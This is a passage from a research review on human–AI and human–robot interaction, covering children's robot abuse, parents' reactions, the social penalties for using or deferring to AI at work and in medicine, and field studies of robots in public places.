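In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita (2023) studied how children's abuse of robots escalates. They first followed nine children from their first encounter with a robot to serious abuse, and from this developed a model with four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse. They then tested the model on many more children and found that each step was linked to what other people nearby were doing.

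| What the child did | What it was linked to | Children observed |
|---|---|---|
| Approached the robot | Other children being there | 522 |
| Abused it mildly | Another child abusing it mildly | 522 |
| Abused it physically | Another child abusing it physically | 522 |
| Went on to more serious abuse | Another child joining in, or encouragement from others | 363 who had already abused it physically |

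These children began as onlookers, much like the people in the café queue, and some then joined in. Seeing another child shove the robot may have shifted their descriptive norm, and hearing friends cheer may have shifted their injunctive one.

The links are correlations, however, and children do not choose their companions at random. Two boys who arrive together may both be boisterous, or both may be reacting to something the robot just did. To rule out these explanations, researchers could look only at children who do not know each other, and compare those who happen to arrive just after someone has kicked the robot with those who arrive just before. The observations also cover only what children did to the robot, not whether a child who had watched or joined in was rougher with a younger brother afterwards.

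Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused a robot in a mall. Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, sum up the children's most common reasons as curiosity, enjoyment and peer pressure. Most of the children considered the robot human-like, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing to it.

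The interviews by Nomura and colleagues suggest that children don't hit robots only because they see them as objects. If Guingrich and Graziano are right that carry-over depends on seeing a mind in the machine, it should be most likely in children who hit a robot they see as human-like. But Nomura and colleagues interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Children who left it alone may have found it just as human-like, so the interviews cannot show whether seeing a robot as human-like makes a child more or less likely to hit it.

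Curiosity also makes the behaviour harder to judge, because a passing adult could easily mistake it for enjoyment of cruelty, especially if the child is laughing.

### Getting children to stop

Polite requests did little to protect the robot in the mall, and stronger or more emotional language did not help much either. Brščić and colleagues therefore had the robot leave before the abuse started. They built a statistical model of when children were likely to abuse it and combined this with a simulation of how pedestrians move. When the predicted risk was high, the robot went to a safer place, such as a busier part of the mall.

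This reduced the abuse but interrupted the robot's work. The approach may have worked because busier places have more adults. If so, their presence was enough to protect the robot, because children expect adults to disapprove. Having more people around does not always help, since Yamada and colleagues found more abuse where other children were already abusing the robot.

Nishiwaki and colleagues tried anger instead. In their laboratory, 23 schoolchildren each met a patrolling robot four times, in varying order. A confederate invited the child to get in its way, and the researchers counted only what the child did while the confederate sat in a corner. In one session the robot stayed calm and simply asked the child to stop. In the others it became angry if the child kept blocking it:

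- The furious robot spoke louder, faster and at a higher pitch, waved its arm and said things like "Get out of the way, now!"
- The quietly angry robot looked down, lowered its pitch and swung its arm as if clenching a fist.
- The scolding robot pointed at the child and lectured in deliberately difficult, adult language.

Children blocked the calm robot an average of 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times. They did not block the quiet and scolding robots reliably less often than the calm one. But the furious robot did not differ reliably from these two either, so the experiment does not establish that fury works better than scolding. The furious robot also did not reliably reduce the total time children spent in its way, partly because a few of them were not deterred by anything it did.

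Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that the furious robot worked because it was frightening. Nine children called it scary, but seven said the same of the scolding robot. Pity seems to have mattered less. Fifteen of the 23 children said that at least some of the robots looked troubled, but only four said they felt sorry for them. Thirteen said they were curious or amused, including one who felt sorry for the robot but said, "I give priority to curiosity". If a robot looks sad when someone mistreats it, as Vázquez advises, children may want to see that reaction again.

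An angry robot also shows children who are only watching that shouting gets people to move. Guingrich and Graziano hoped that children would learn patience from a patient assistant, and by the same reasoning children could learn to shout from a furious one. Nishiwaki and colleagues consider it an open question whether robots should express anger at all, and suggest that a robot should get angry only with children who persistently ignore polite requests.

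Each child in this experiment faced the robot without other children present, but abuse in public often involves several children. Yamada and colleagues found that abuse is very hard to stop once several children have joined in, and recommended stopping the first child. An angry robot might help at that stage, but it might also draw a crowd.

### What parents say they would do

A child who sees a sibling slam a smart speaker on the table also sees how their parents respond. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, reports an experiment on parents' reactions that she and three colleagues first published in 2022. They recruited 332 US parents of children aged three to twelve. Each parent watched one video of a 20-year-old actress, introduced as Rachael, and imagined their own child behaving as she did.

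Rachael played a game in which a Nao robot, a smart speaker or a tablet gave clues about an animal, and she guessed wrong four times. In the neutral videos she gave up with a sigh, and in the aggressive ones she lost her temper. She reacted in words, through physical actions or both, so in the aggressive videos she cursed at the device, shook or slammed it, or did both. The two kinds of behaviour, three devices and three forms of expression made 18 versions, and about 18 parents watched each.

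| Parents' answers | Aggressive behaviour | Neutral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Concern if their child acted this way (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.02 |
| Would reprimand the child (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 2.18 |
| Would take the device away (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 1.98 |
| Sympathy for the device (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 2.93 |
| Said that the device was mistreated | 72% | 12% |

The difference in concern is large, at nearly one standard deviation. But most concerned parents seem to have been thinking about the child. Of the 214 who said they would be concerned, 29% mentioned a lack of patience and perseverance, 24% a lack of emotional control, 24% aggressive or rude behaviour, and 14% bad language.

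The 214 parents behind the figure for patience include some who had seen only the neutral behaviour. A parent who watched Rachael give up on a guessing game might well worry about perseverance, which has nothing to do with how anyone treats a machine. Naggita does not separate the two groups' reasons, so we can't tell how often patience was the main worry after an outburst.

The reasons parents give for objecting to an outburst could affect what children learn. A mother who says "calm down, it's only a game" is teaching self-control, and one who says "don't break it" is teaching care for property. In either case, a child listening nearby learns that she disapproves of the outburst, but not that she would disapprove of someone calmly ordering a smart speaker around all day.

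Parents may also intervene less than their ratings suggest. In response to an open question about how they would react, only 25% of those who had seen the aggressive behaviour wrote that they would reprimand or correct the child. Another 19% wrote that they would use it to teach something. These figures are probably too low, because people often leave things out of short written answers, but it is also easier to agree that one would tell a child off than to do it. If the parent does nothing, a sibling who is watching has no sign that anything was wrong.

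The device mattered less than the researchers had expected. They had predicted that parents would report the most concern and mistreatment for the robot. Across the aggressive and neutral videos together, 52% of parents thought the smart speaker was mistreated, compared with 42% for the robot and 33% for the tablet. Only the difference between the speaker and the tablet was statistically reliable. Concern was about the same for the speaker (3.73) and the robot (3.69), and slightly but not reliably lower for the tablet (3.37).

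One explanation is that a talking device doesn't need arms or a face to seem like something a person can mistreat. Parents rated the speaker at least as human-like as the robot, perhaps because they were more used to speakers. However, Rachael shook the robot but slammed the speaker and the tablet, so parents may have been reacting partly to a rougher attack. Comparing the speaker with the tablet avoids this problem, and suggests that a speaker seems more capable of being mistreated than a tablet, even when both talk and play the same game.

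The similar levels of concern also suggest that parents would dislike such an outburst whatever its target. The experiment did not include a version in which Rachael loses her temper with a jigsaw puzzle. If that worried parents just as much, their concern would have little to do with AI.

Watching an adult rather than a child may also have distorted the parents' answers. Swearing would startle most parents more from a four-year-old than from a 20-year-old, but they may see a four-year-old who hits a tablet as merely tired. Parents had to imagine their own child doing what the adult did, and they may have pictured quite different scenes. Naggita acknowledges that parents might react differently to their own children in person, and says the pandemic ruled out testing this.

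### A nonsense word taught by a machine

Hiniker and colleagues tested whether children who learn a way of speaking from a machine then use it with people. Sweeney cited this study for the opposite conclusion to Guingrich and Graziano's, and both are partly right.

Twenty-two children aged five to ten talked to an animated character on a tablet, while a researcher in another room secretly supplied the character's side of the conversation. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to speed it up. All the children learned to do this, 14 of them without a reminder. They then talked to a second character, a parent and a researcher they had not met, in that order. Each of these partners slowed down at some point, and nobody mentioned the word. Parents also tried speaking slowly again at home.

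| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

So a verbal habit can pass from a machine to people within minutes, as Guingrich and Graziano say. But the children did not treat everybody alike, which supports Sweeney. They said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the second character, whereas 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, as if sharing a joke. One girl told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" Most children waited politely for the researcher to finish the slow question. Some smirked or glanced at their parent, so they had probably noticed the slowness and chosen not to mention it.

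A child in the café might therefore speak politely to the waiter after bossing the robot about, because the waiter is a stranger. If carry-over does happen in children, it may appear first at home. The experiments with adults mostly measured how people treated strangers, such as Taylor with the bear pun, so they could have missed effects on family and friends. This is speculative, since the children were mostly joking with their parents rather than being rude to them.

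The study had only 22 children, so the true share who would use the word with a stranger could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 40%. In the laboratory, every child also met the researcher last, in an interview, which is more formal than a chat with a parent. No group learned the word from a person, so it is unclear whether the children would have used it differently if a babysitter had taught it to them.

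A larger difficulty is that "bungo" is unlike ordinary curtness. The character openly taught it as a trick, and anyone who uses it knows where it came from. A child who gradually stops saying "please" may not notice, and children who are unaware of a habit will find it hard to limit it to machines. Hiniker similarly acknowledges in a University of Washington announcement (2021) that agents might still subtly influence children's tone or choice of words with other people.

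The 2021 study may be more relevant to toys that run on language models than to the smart speakers of its time. A person secretly supplied the characters' replies, so they could hold an open-ended conversation, which assistants then could not. But the children talked to the characters for only part of one session. A toy that a child talks to every evening for a year might seem more like a friend, and Hiniker and colleagues found that children's behaviour depended heavily on how close they were to whoever they were talking to.

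### Rewarding "please"

Companies responded to parents' worries before there was much evidence. In 2018, Amazon introduced Magic Word, which gives children "positive reinforcement" when they say "please" while asking Alexa a question. Google released a similar feature, Pretty Please, the same year. Parents had to switch these features on, according to BBC Science Focus. Amazon was still promoting Magic Word in 2021, when it launched a children's version of its Echo Dot speaker in Britain.

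Norm leakage depends on curt requests working as well as polite ones, but Magic Word rewards polite requests. That could well get children to say "please" to Alexa, at least until the novelty wears off.

Parents presumably care more about whether children say "please" to people than to Alexa. If children keep the way they talk to machines separate from the way they talk to strangers, as the findings of Hiniker and colleagues suggest, shouting at Alexa may do little harm to their manners, and saying "please" to it may do little to improve them.

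The feature might work better if parents took part. In the study, "bungo" caught on at home because parents and children enjoyed it together. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that assistants could introduce more useful routines for families to practise, such as naming one's feelings or asking clarifying questions. The speaker would then only introduce the routine, and family members would mostly practise it with each other.

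They also recommend that assistants make clear that they are not people, for instance by using a robotic voice. The two aims are compatible, since an assistant with a robotic voice can still praise a child for saying "please", but requiring children to treat an assistant as politely as a person may blur the distinction between them.

Parents' own commands could undermine the feature. A girl whom Alexa praises for saying "please" learns that people ought to be polite to it, but if she hears her parents bark orders at it all day, she also learns that in practice people aren't. If the litter research applies here, her parents' example will influence her more than the praise.

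A trial could test all this by switching the feature on in a random half of families that already own a speaker. Researchers would count how often the children say "please" to the speaker, to their siblings and to an unfamiliar adult, then count again some months after switching the feature off. They would also need to record how the parents speak to the device. If the children's manners are more closely linked to how their parents give it commands than to the feature, families could benefit more from changing how the adults talk than from turning the feature on.

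## How people judge those who rely on AI or defer to it

People think badly of someone who insults an AI, but they can also think badly of someone who merely uses one. Most of the evidence comes from workplaces, where colleagues, managers and clients see how a person works and decide how far to trust them. What they see varies. An accountant might do any of these things:

- She uses a chatbot as a tool, for instance to tidy the wording of a report.
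- She accepts its advice over her own judgement, and changes a figure she had thought was right.
- She lets it settle a moral or personal question, such as which member of her team to dismiss.

Deferring to an AI means replacing one's own judgement with the AI's, as she does when she changes the figure or lets the chatbot choose whom to dismiss. This is different from the deferential tone found in 0.4% of the Claude conversations, since someone can address a chatbot curtly and still follow its advice exactly.

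Most experiments are about AI as a tool, but many mention the AI only in a single phrase. A participant who reads that a colleague "used AI" may therefore picture anything from a spelling check to an AI-written report that no human has read.

### Lazier and less competent

In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants, Reif, Larrick and Soll's *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse ratings for competence and motivation. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster on an earlier version of the research, reports that participants considered employees who got help from AI lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who got help from other sources or had no help. Those sources included colleagues and other software, according to Fuqua School of Business' *Should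 You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*. Asking a colleague also saves effort, so the penalty isn't simply for getting help.

These opinions affected hiring. In an experiment reported on The Lowdown Blog (2025), 1,667 participants chose whether to hire a candidate who used AI every day or one who never did. Participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire the daily user, but the difference depended on how often participants used AI.

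*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found in 13 experiments that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust fell about as consistently when disclosure was mandatory as when it was voluntary, and it fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

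### Engineers reviewing the same code

AI may make a person's work worse, so a fair test of how people judge AI users has to keep the work the same. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, in which 1,026 engineers at a large technology company were shown a snippet of code and some were told that its author had used AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that reviewers rated the author's competence at 6.80 on an 11-point scale if they believed the author had worked alone, and 6.18 if they believed AI had helped (d = 0.31). Their ratings of the code itself did not differ reliably.

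It is reasonable for reviewers to lower their ratings somewhat, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI wrote part of it. But if that were their only reason, they would do so whether or not they used AI themselves. Engineers who had never used the company's AI assistant lowered their ratings by 0.90 points, while those who had used it showed no reliable penalty. The non-users may have overestimated how much of the work AI had done, or they may have disapproved of using it.

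Reviewers rated women 0.83 points lower for using AI and men 0.41 points lower. With about 256 reviewers in each of the four groups, the 0.42-point gap has a standard error of about 0.25 and falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weaker evidence of a double standard than it appears. Men who had not used the assistant gave the largest penalty, rating women 1.79 points lower for using AI, which LeadDev reports as a 26% drop.

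A test of job applications seems to point the same way. According to Fortune (2026), the former Meta strategist Zehra Chatoo gave reviewers identical résumés under the name Emily or James Clarke and said that AI had helped write them. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness and twice as likely to doubt her competence. But all of them believed that AI had been involved, so they might have doubted Emily more even without it. The engineers in Acar and colleagues' experiment also rated women lower overall (6.21 against 6.77).

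### Doctors who consult AI

The clearest comparison between using AI as a tool and deferring to it comes from medicine. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals each read one of three versions of a story about a doctor who prescribes a new diabetes drug, then rate the doctor.

| How the doctor used generative AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Overall competence (1 to 7) | Patient's healthcare experience (1 to 5) |
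|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main tool for deciding | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The doctor's rated skill was about 0.6 standard deviations lower when the doctor checked a decision with AI, and about 1.4 lower when the doctor relied on AI to make it. The second drop is several times the penalty that engineers imposed on colleagues, though differences between the professions and the questions may explain part of the gap.

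The clinicians still rated AI's usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint. Their low opinion of the doctor who relied on it may have been partly justified. Yang, Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor who consults AI first may find it harder to consider other diagnoses. The survey ran in August and September 2024, and clinicians' views may have changed as the systems improved. Only a small share of the roughly 4,000 people on the mailing list took part.

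Patients also disapprove of doctors who use AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 US adults advertisements for family doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and treatment or never did. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent, by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Every advertisement mentioned AI, so part of the gap could come from people favoring doctors who promise never to use it. The penalty did not vary reliably with the doctor's gender, age or race, which is evidence against a general rule that people penalize women more than men for using AI.

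### Taking the machine's advice

In the experiments so far, participants judged people from descriptions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested what people do when someone who matters to their career can see them defer to AI. Almog hired 450 freelancers on the jobs platform Upwork to sort images into categories. For each image, a worker gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who got a second job at twice the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

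Workers who knew the evaluator could see them switch to the AI's answer did so in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for other workers. This made them less accurate (76.4% against 79.1%), because they rejected good advice without getting better at spotting bad advice. They did this even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. Telling workers that the evaluator had heard about their strong record on the platform did not help.

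After the job, each worker in Almog's study chose whether the employer's public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy.

Their fear was justified. When returning workers rated each other, they treated three extra switches to the AI's answer as slightly worse than one wrong answer, although they had a financial reason to pick whoever would be most accurate. Someone who reaches the same accuracy with less help may well be more skilled, but that extra skill mattered less because the next job also came with AI.

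### Who gets the blame

Deferring to AI can also protect a professional from being held liable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants held the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

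People judge someone especially harshly for ignoring a correct warning from an AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

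These findings are compatible with those of Yang, Dai and colleagues because the observers were answering different questions. Clinicians who rate a colleague's skill don't know how the case will turn out, and they take reliance on AI as a sign of weakness. Jurors know that a patient came to harm, and the AI's agreement makes the doctor's decision look like one that others would have made. Doctors therefore have reason to play down their use of AI among colleagues and to follow AI when a mistake could end in court. They could defer too much because they fear blame, or too little because they fear looking weak.

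Judges may face pressure to protect both their image and their careers. Almog cites research by Angelova and colleagues in which judges changed how they used algorithmic recommendations when they faced more public scrutiny. But the scrutiny came around the time of their re-election, so the study cannot separate the two pressures.

### Handing over a personal matter

People seem to mind others' use of AI more in personal matters than in technical ones. Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that observers criticised people much less for using AI to write code or organise schedules than for using it in social tasks (University of Kent, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*). In social tasks, observers thought the person lacked effort and cared less about what the task represented.

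In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse whose managing director sends a colleague a notice of dismissal. The letter was the same for everyone, but half the participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT. That half trusted him less than the others did (2.38 against 2.81, d = 0.46).

In a separate set of written interviews, Schilke and Reimann asked people about a manager who had used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. They analysed the answers of the 76 who thought this was inappropriate. One objected that the manager was "not paying attention herself" to the candidates. Others called her use of ChatGPT insincere, or wondered who would be accountable. These respondents were mostly concerned with what the manager owed to others, whereas Van der Rijt and colleagues argued that deferring to a chatbot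 offends the user's own dignity.

None of this quite tests how people judge someone who hands a moral decision to AI. The managing director used ChatGPT to write the letter, and participants could assume he had decided on the dismissal himself. An experiment could keep the letter the same and vary whether the director or the AI chose whom to dismiss. It should also include a director who followed a human consultant's advice, because people may dislike any manager who lets someone else make such a choice.

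### How the penalty could sustain itself

A low opinion of AI users becomes a social norm when people expect others to share it and act on it. Some people do act on it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had people count emojis in five pictures for a bonus of up to £1, and let them click a button to see an AI's answers. The researchers then gave 40 pence each to 491 other people in Britain, who could keep the money or spend it to destroy the bonuses of those who had got every answer right. Each penny they spent destroyed five pence of someone's bonus.

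| Pictures solved with AI | Average share of bonus destroyed when the use was visible | Average share destroyed when the user reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants also destroyed 9.8% of the bonuses of people who had no access to AI, so some of the destruction was spite. The rest grew with each use of AI, even though the rules allowed it. Counting emojis has no purpose beyond the work itself, and using AI earns the money with almost no effort. Drafting a report with AI might anger people much less. Participants also judged all 13 cases in a row, which made the differences between them obvious.

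People who said they had not used AI lost slightly more than people whose records showed they had not used it. Niszczota and Grützner take this as a sign that people distrust denials. But the difference is less than two percentage points, and people who denied using AI did not lose reliably more than those who never had the chance to use it.

Punishment gives people a reason to hide their use, even if discovery is worse than confession. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a worker an amount *D* of trust, and that being exposed costs a larger amount *E*. If the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding costs *pE* on average, so a worker who cares only about trust will hide whenever

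*p* < *D*/*E*.

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) suggests that honesty may be the better policy because exposure damages trust the most, but this is good advice only where exposure is likely. If exposure damages trust twice as much as disclosure, hiding AI use does less damage on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%.

People feel strong pressure to hide their AI use where they depend on their reputation. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, reviews research in which many workers conceal their AI use and novices are penalized more for it than established professionals. Other people avoid AI altogether. Çıtak describes a survey of 919 engineers in which 61% of those who expected hardly any penalty from their manager had adopted the company's AI assistant, compared with 33%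 of those who expected a large one. People who dislike AI may also be quicker to expect a penalty, so fear of one may not explain the whole gap.

Hiding AI use can distort the descriptive norm, or people's sense of how common AI use is. If 60 people in an office of 100 use AI and 40 of them hide it, their colleagues will know of only 20 users. AI use then looks unusual, which makes it seem less legitimate and gives users more reason to hide it. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because the news covers lawyers whose chatbots invented court rulings but not those whose chatbots found real ones.

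Most links in this chain have some support, but the claim that people underestimate others' AI use has the least. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey, so others probably hear of less use than there is. The study does not show how much use people assume. UCLA Anderson Review describes a survey in which 93% of firms underestimated their competitors' use of one or both of two technologies, by about 25 percentage points on average. After learning the true figures, 44.3% planned to adopt robotics by 2027, against 37.6% of firms that had not learned them. Colleagues work more closely together than competitors do, but they also have reasons to hide their AI use.

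### Does the penalty fade as AI becomes common?

Schilke and Reimann (2026) predict that if people lose trust for using AI because it seems unusual, they will lose less as AI use becomes routine. In the dismissal experiment, participants who heard about ChatGPT considered the director's way of working less typical. Those who considered it less typical also thought he was less committed and less authentic. The links between typicality and these two judgments are correlations between questionnaire answers, so they fit the prediction without proving it.

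Several studies compare observers who are more and less used to AI:

| Study | Observers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | Engineers who had and had not used an AI assistant | Only those who had not used it imposed a reliable penalty |
| Niszczota and Grützner | More and less regular users of language models | Regular users' punishment rose less steeply with AI use |
| University of Arizona | People more and less familiar with AI | Even frequent users trusted people less after disclosure |
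| Reis and colleagues | Adults under and over 45 | Younger people penalised doctors more |

The strongest evidence that the penalty can disappear comes from *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Nearly all of the engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code at least occasionally. A sentence with each piece stated whether its author had used AI. The engineers rated authors who had used AI as almost exactly as competent as those who had not (a difference of −0.03 on a standardised scale, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). On the same scale, the penalty in Acar and colleagues' experiment would be about −0.28.

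If only some reviewers noticed the sentence, the average would understate the penalty imposed by those who did. A penalty of 0.28 among those who noticed would produce an average inside the confidence interval if fewer than about 46% of reviewers noticed (0.13 divided by 0.28). Butler and colleagues did not ask reviewers whether they had noticed, but 28 of the 238 written comments on code with an AI label mentioned AI, compared with 7 of the 236 on code without one. People can notice a label without commenting on it, so these counts don't show how many reviewers noticed.

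The same engineers rated code lower when its author was labelled junior, which shows that a label could affect their ratings. But the author's job title appeared at the top of the page beside a name and photo, where it was much easier to notice.

Microsoft also sells AI tools for programmers, so its engineers know that the company approves of them. But people can disapprove of using AI even where it is common. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) found that computing students felt ashamed of using AI even when the course rules allowed it, and that some of them shamed others, including, in one case, a teacher who had used it to come up with ideas. Students are supposed to learn from their work, and AI can prevent that however many classmates use it, whereas an engineer's aim at work is to produce working code. Whether people approve of using AI for a task may therefore depend more on the task's purpose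 than on how many people use AI for it.

This would explain why the results for doctors and engineers differ. Patients may use chatbots every day and still expect a doctor to make the diagnosis. Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know more about AI's limitations, although they had not planned to compare people by age and treat the result with caution.

None of these studies assigned people at random to become familiar with AI. Engineers who adopt it early may have respected AI users before they adopted it, and Microsoft differs from Acar and colleagues' company in many ways besides how many people use AI. A better test would tell a random half of reviewers how many of their colleagues actually use AI, then compare how the two halves rate the same work. If the informed half penalized AI use less, concealment would be partly responsible for the penalty.

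### What employers can do

Requiring a whole team to use AI removes one reason for the penalty, because using it no longer suggests that someone is lazier than the rest. But managers can still notice who accepts the AI's advice most often. Almog's experiment suggests that workers would reject good advice if their appraisers were shown how often they followed the AI. An employer may need records of AI advice to investigate mistakes, but it can keep them out of routine appraisals. It could also ask staff to note why they overrode a recommendation, so that a sensible decision doesn't look careless if it turns out badly.

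Requiring disclosure is riskier because people who comply lose trust they would have kept by successfully hiding their AI use. Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement, for instance with software that detects AI-written text, could motivate people to comply. But if a detector wrongly flagged someone's own work, that person would face the same penalty as someone caught hiding AI use, and colleagues might not believe their denial.

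How people react to a disclosure also depends on what it says. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that not every disclosure in news articles reduced readers' trust, and that the effect varied with the level of detail. The Johns Hopkins clinicians rated a doctor who used AI to check a decision much more highly than one who relied on it. A label such as "AI used" hides that difference. Employers could ask staff to state what the AI did and who checked the result, which would also help anyone who has to rely on the work.

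An employer can also try to change what people consider normal. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague who disclosed using AI for a project. This penalty depended partly on workplace culture. An employer could publish anonymous figures on how many staff use AI, and for which tasks, which would correct any underestimate of how common it is without identifying anyone. Senior staff could disclose their use first, since they can better withstand some damage to their reputation, though rank doesn't always protect people, as with the teacher whom students shamed.

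*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people were less inclined to help coworkers who worked with AI, because they saw those coworkers as dependent on it. An employee who uses AI because their company told them to could therefore lose colleagues' help when the AI gets something wrong.

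## Robots in public places: what passers-by do and how operators and authorities respond

Passers-by on a pavement have somewhere to go, unlike participants in a staged experiment, who sit at a table with a robot and have little to look at except the person mistreating it. Evidence of what passers-by do comes from field studies, which count or describe the behaviour of many people, and from news reports of single incidents, which show that something happened but not how often.

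### Free cookies

The best count of people ignoring a robot comes from *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), an experiment on whether people distrust a robot that is too generous. A Nao robot stood on a table at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, holding a box of cookies. A hidden operator made it call out to passers-by, saying it had cookies left over from a meal with friends. Half the time, it also offered two dollars to anyone who ate one. In other sessions, a young man made the same offers.

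The researchers counted everyone who clearly noticed the offer and kept walking. They left out people who wore headphones or never looked up. By this count, 388 people ignored the robot and 17 ignored the man.

These totals can't be compared directly, because more people may have walked past the robot. The final analysis included 116 people who stopped for the robot and 108 who stopped for the man, so about 77% of those who noticed the robot ignored it, compared with about 14% of those who noticed the man. These shares are approximate because Lebrun and colleagues excluded 27 people who had stopped, for reasons such as dietary restrictions, and may have counted someone who walked past the robot twice as two people. Neither problem could plausibly explain such a large gap.

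People who stopped treated the robot much as they treated the man:

| Offer | Accepted from the robot | Accepted from the man |
|---|---|---|
| A cookie | 61% | 65% |
| A cookie and two dollars | 30% | 24% |

Money made the robot's and the man's offers less attractive because people suspected a hidden reason. Of the 60 people the robot offered money, 28 mentioned such suspicions, for example that the cookie might be poisoned, as did 22 of the 54 people the man offered money.

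The table is weaker evidence for the "computers as social actors" hypothesis than it looks, because most people who noticed the robot never got as far as considering its offer, and those who stopped may have been the ones most inclined to treat it as a social being. The experiment shows that some people are suspicious of a robot in the way they would be of a person, while most feel free to walk away from it when they would not walk away from a person.

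Lebrun and colleagues classify ignoring the robot as antisocial, which is debatable, since few people would call it rude to walk past a talking advertisement. Their abuse category includes touching the robot and taking the cookies it was holding before it had spoken to the person. Taking the cookies is close to theft, but people may touch a robot only out of curiosity.

Some people were friendly. Three waved back at the robot, and one of them returned several times a day to greet it, even after the experimenter told him that it was not autonomous. A woman said she accepted a cookie because it was polite.

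Other people in the corridor would mostly have seen passers-by ignore the robot. If that changes a descriptive norm, onlookers learn that people don't have to answer a machine, which is much milder than learning that people insult it.

### An insult in a church

*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a robot in a large working church in the United Kingdom that also attracts tourists. For three days, the robot, a head with a projected face, asked visitors about their visit and answered questions about the building's history. It spoke six languages, in voices with feminine features.

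One group of visitors kept steering the conversation away from the church. The researchers had programmed the robot to end conversations that repeatedly went off topic, and when it ended this one, a member of the group called it "a whore". Ending the conversation seems to have provoked the insult, whereas some chatbots end conversations in response to abuse.

The researchers had not expected this in a church, where people usually show respect. A single case can't show whether the feminine voice mattered, but the insult fits the sexual pattern of abuse that Cercas Curry and colleagues found in conversations with chatbots. Blair and colleagues do not describe how the rest of the group reacted.

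When one person talked to the robot, strangers gathered to watch, sometimes getting in the way of people trying to move through the building. Many adults and children touched its face, despite the plinth in front of it. The researcher on duty let them, and intervened only when someone tried to roll the head, which could have damaged its motors.

Two visitors said they avoided the robot because other people might notice them. One used ChatGPT happily at work and at home but did not want to be seen using "AI in public". The other worried that the robot would start talking, disturb the quiet and make people look. These visitors resemble the workers who hide their use of AI from colleagues, although their careers were not at stake. Bystanders can discourage people from using a robot without saying anything. The quiet of the church probably strengthened this effect, which might be small in a noisy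 café.

All of this comes from one researcher's field notes. Blair and colleagues decided not to film visitors because asking for consent beforehand would have made the conversations less natural. Their list of visitors' behaviour is deliberately incomplete and gives no totals, so designers can use it to see what they should prepare for, but not to judge what is typical.

### Helping a stuck robot

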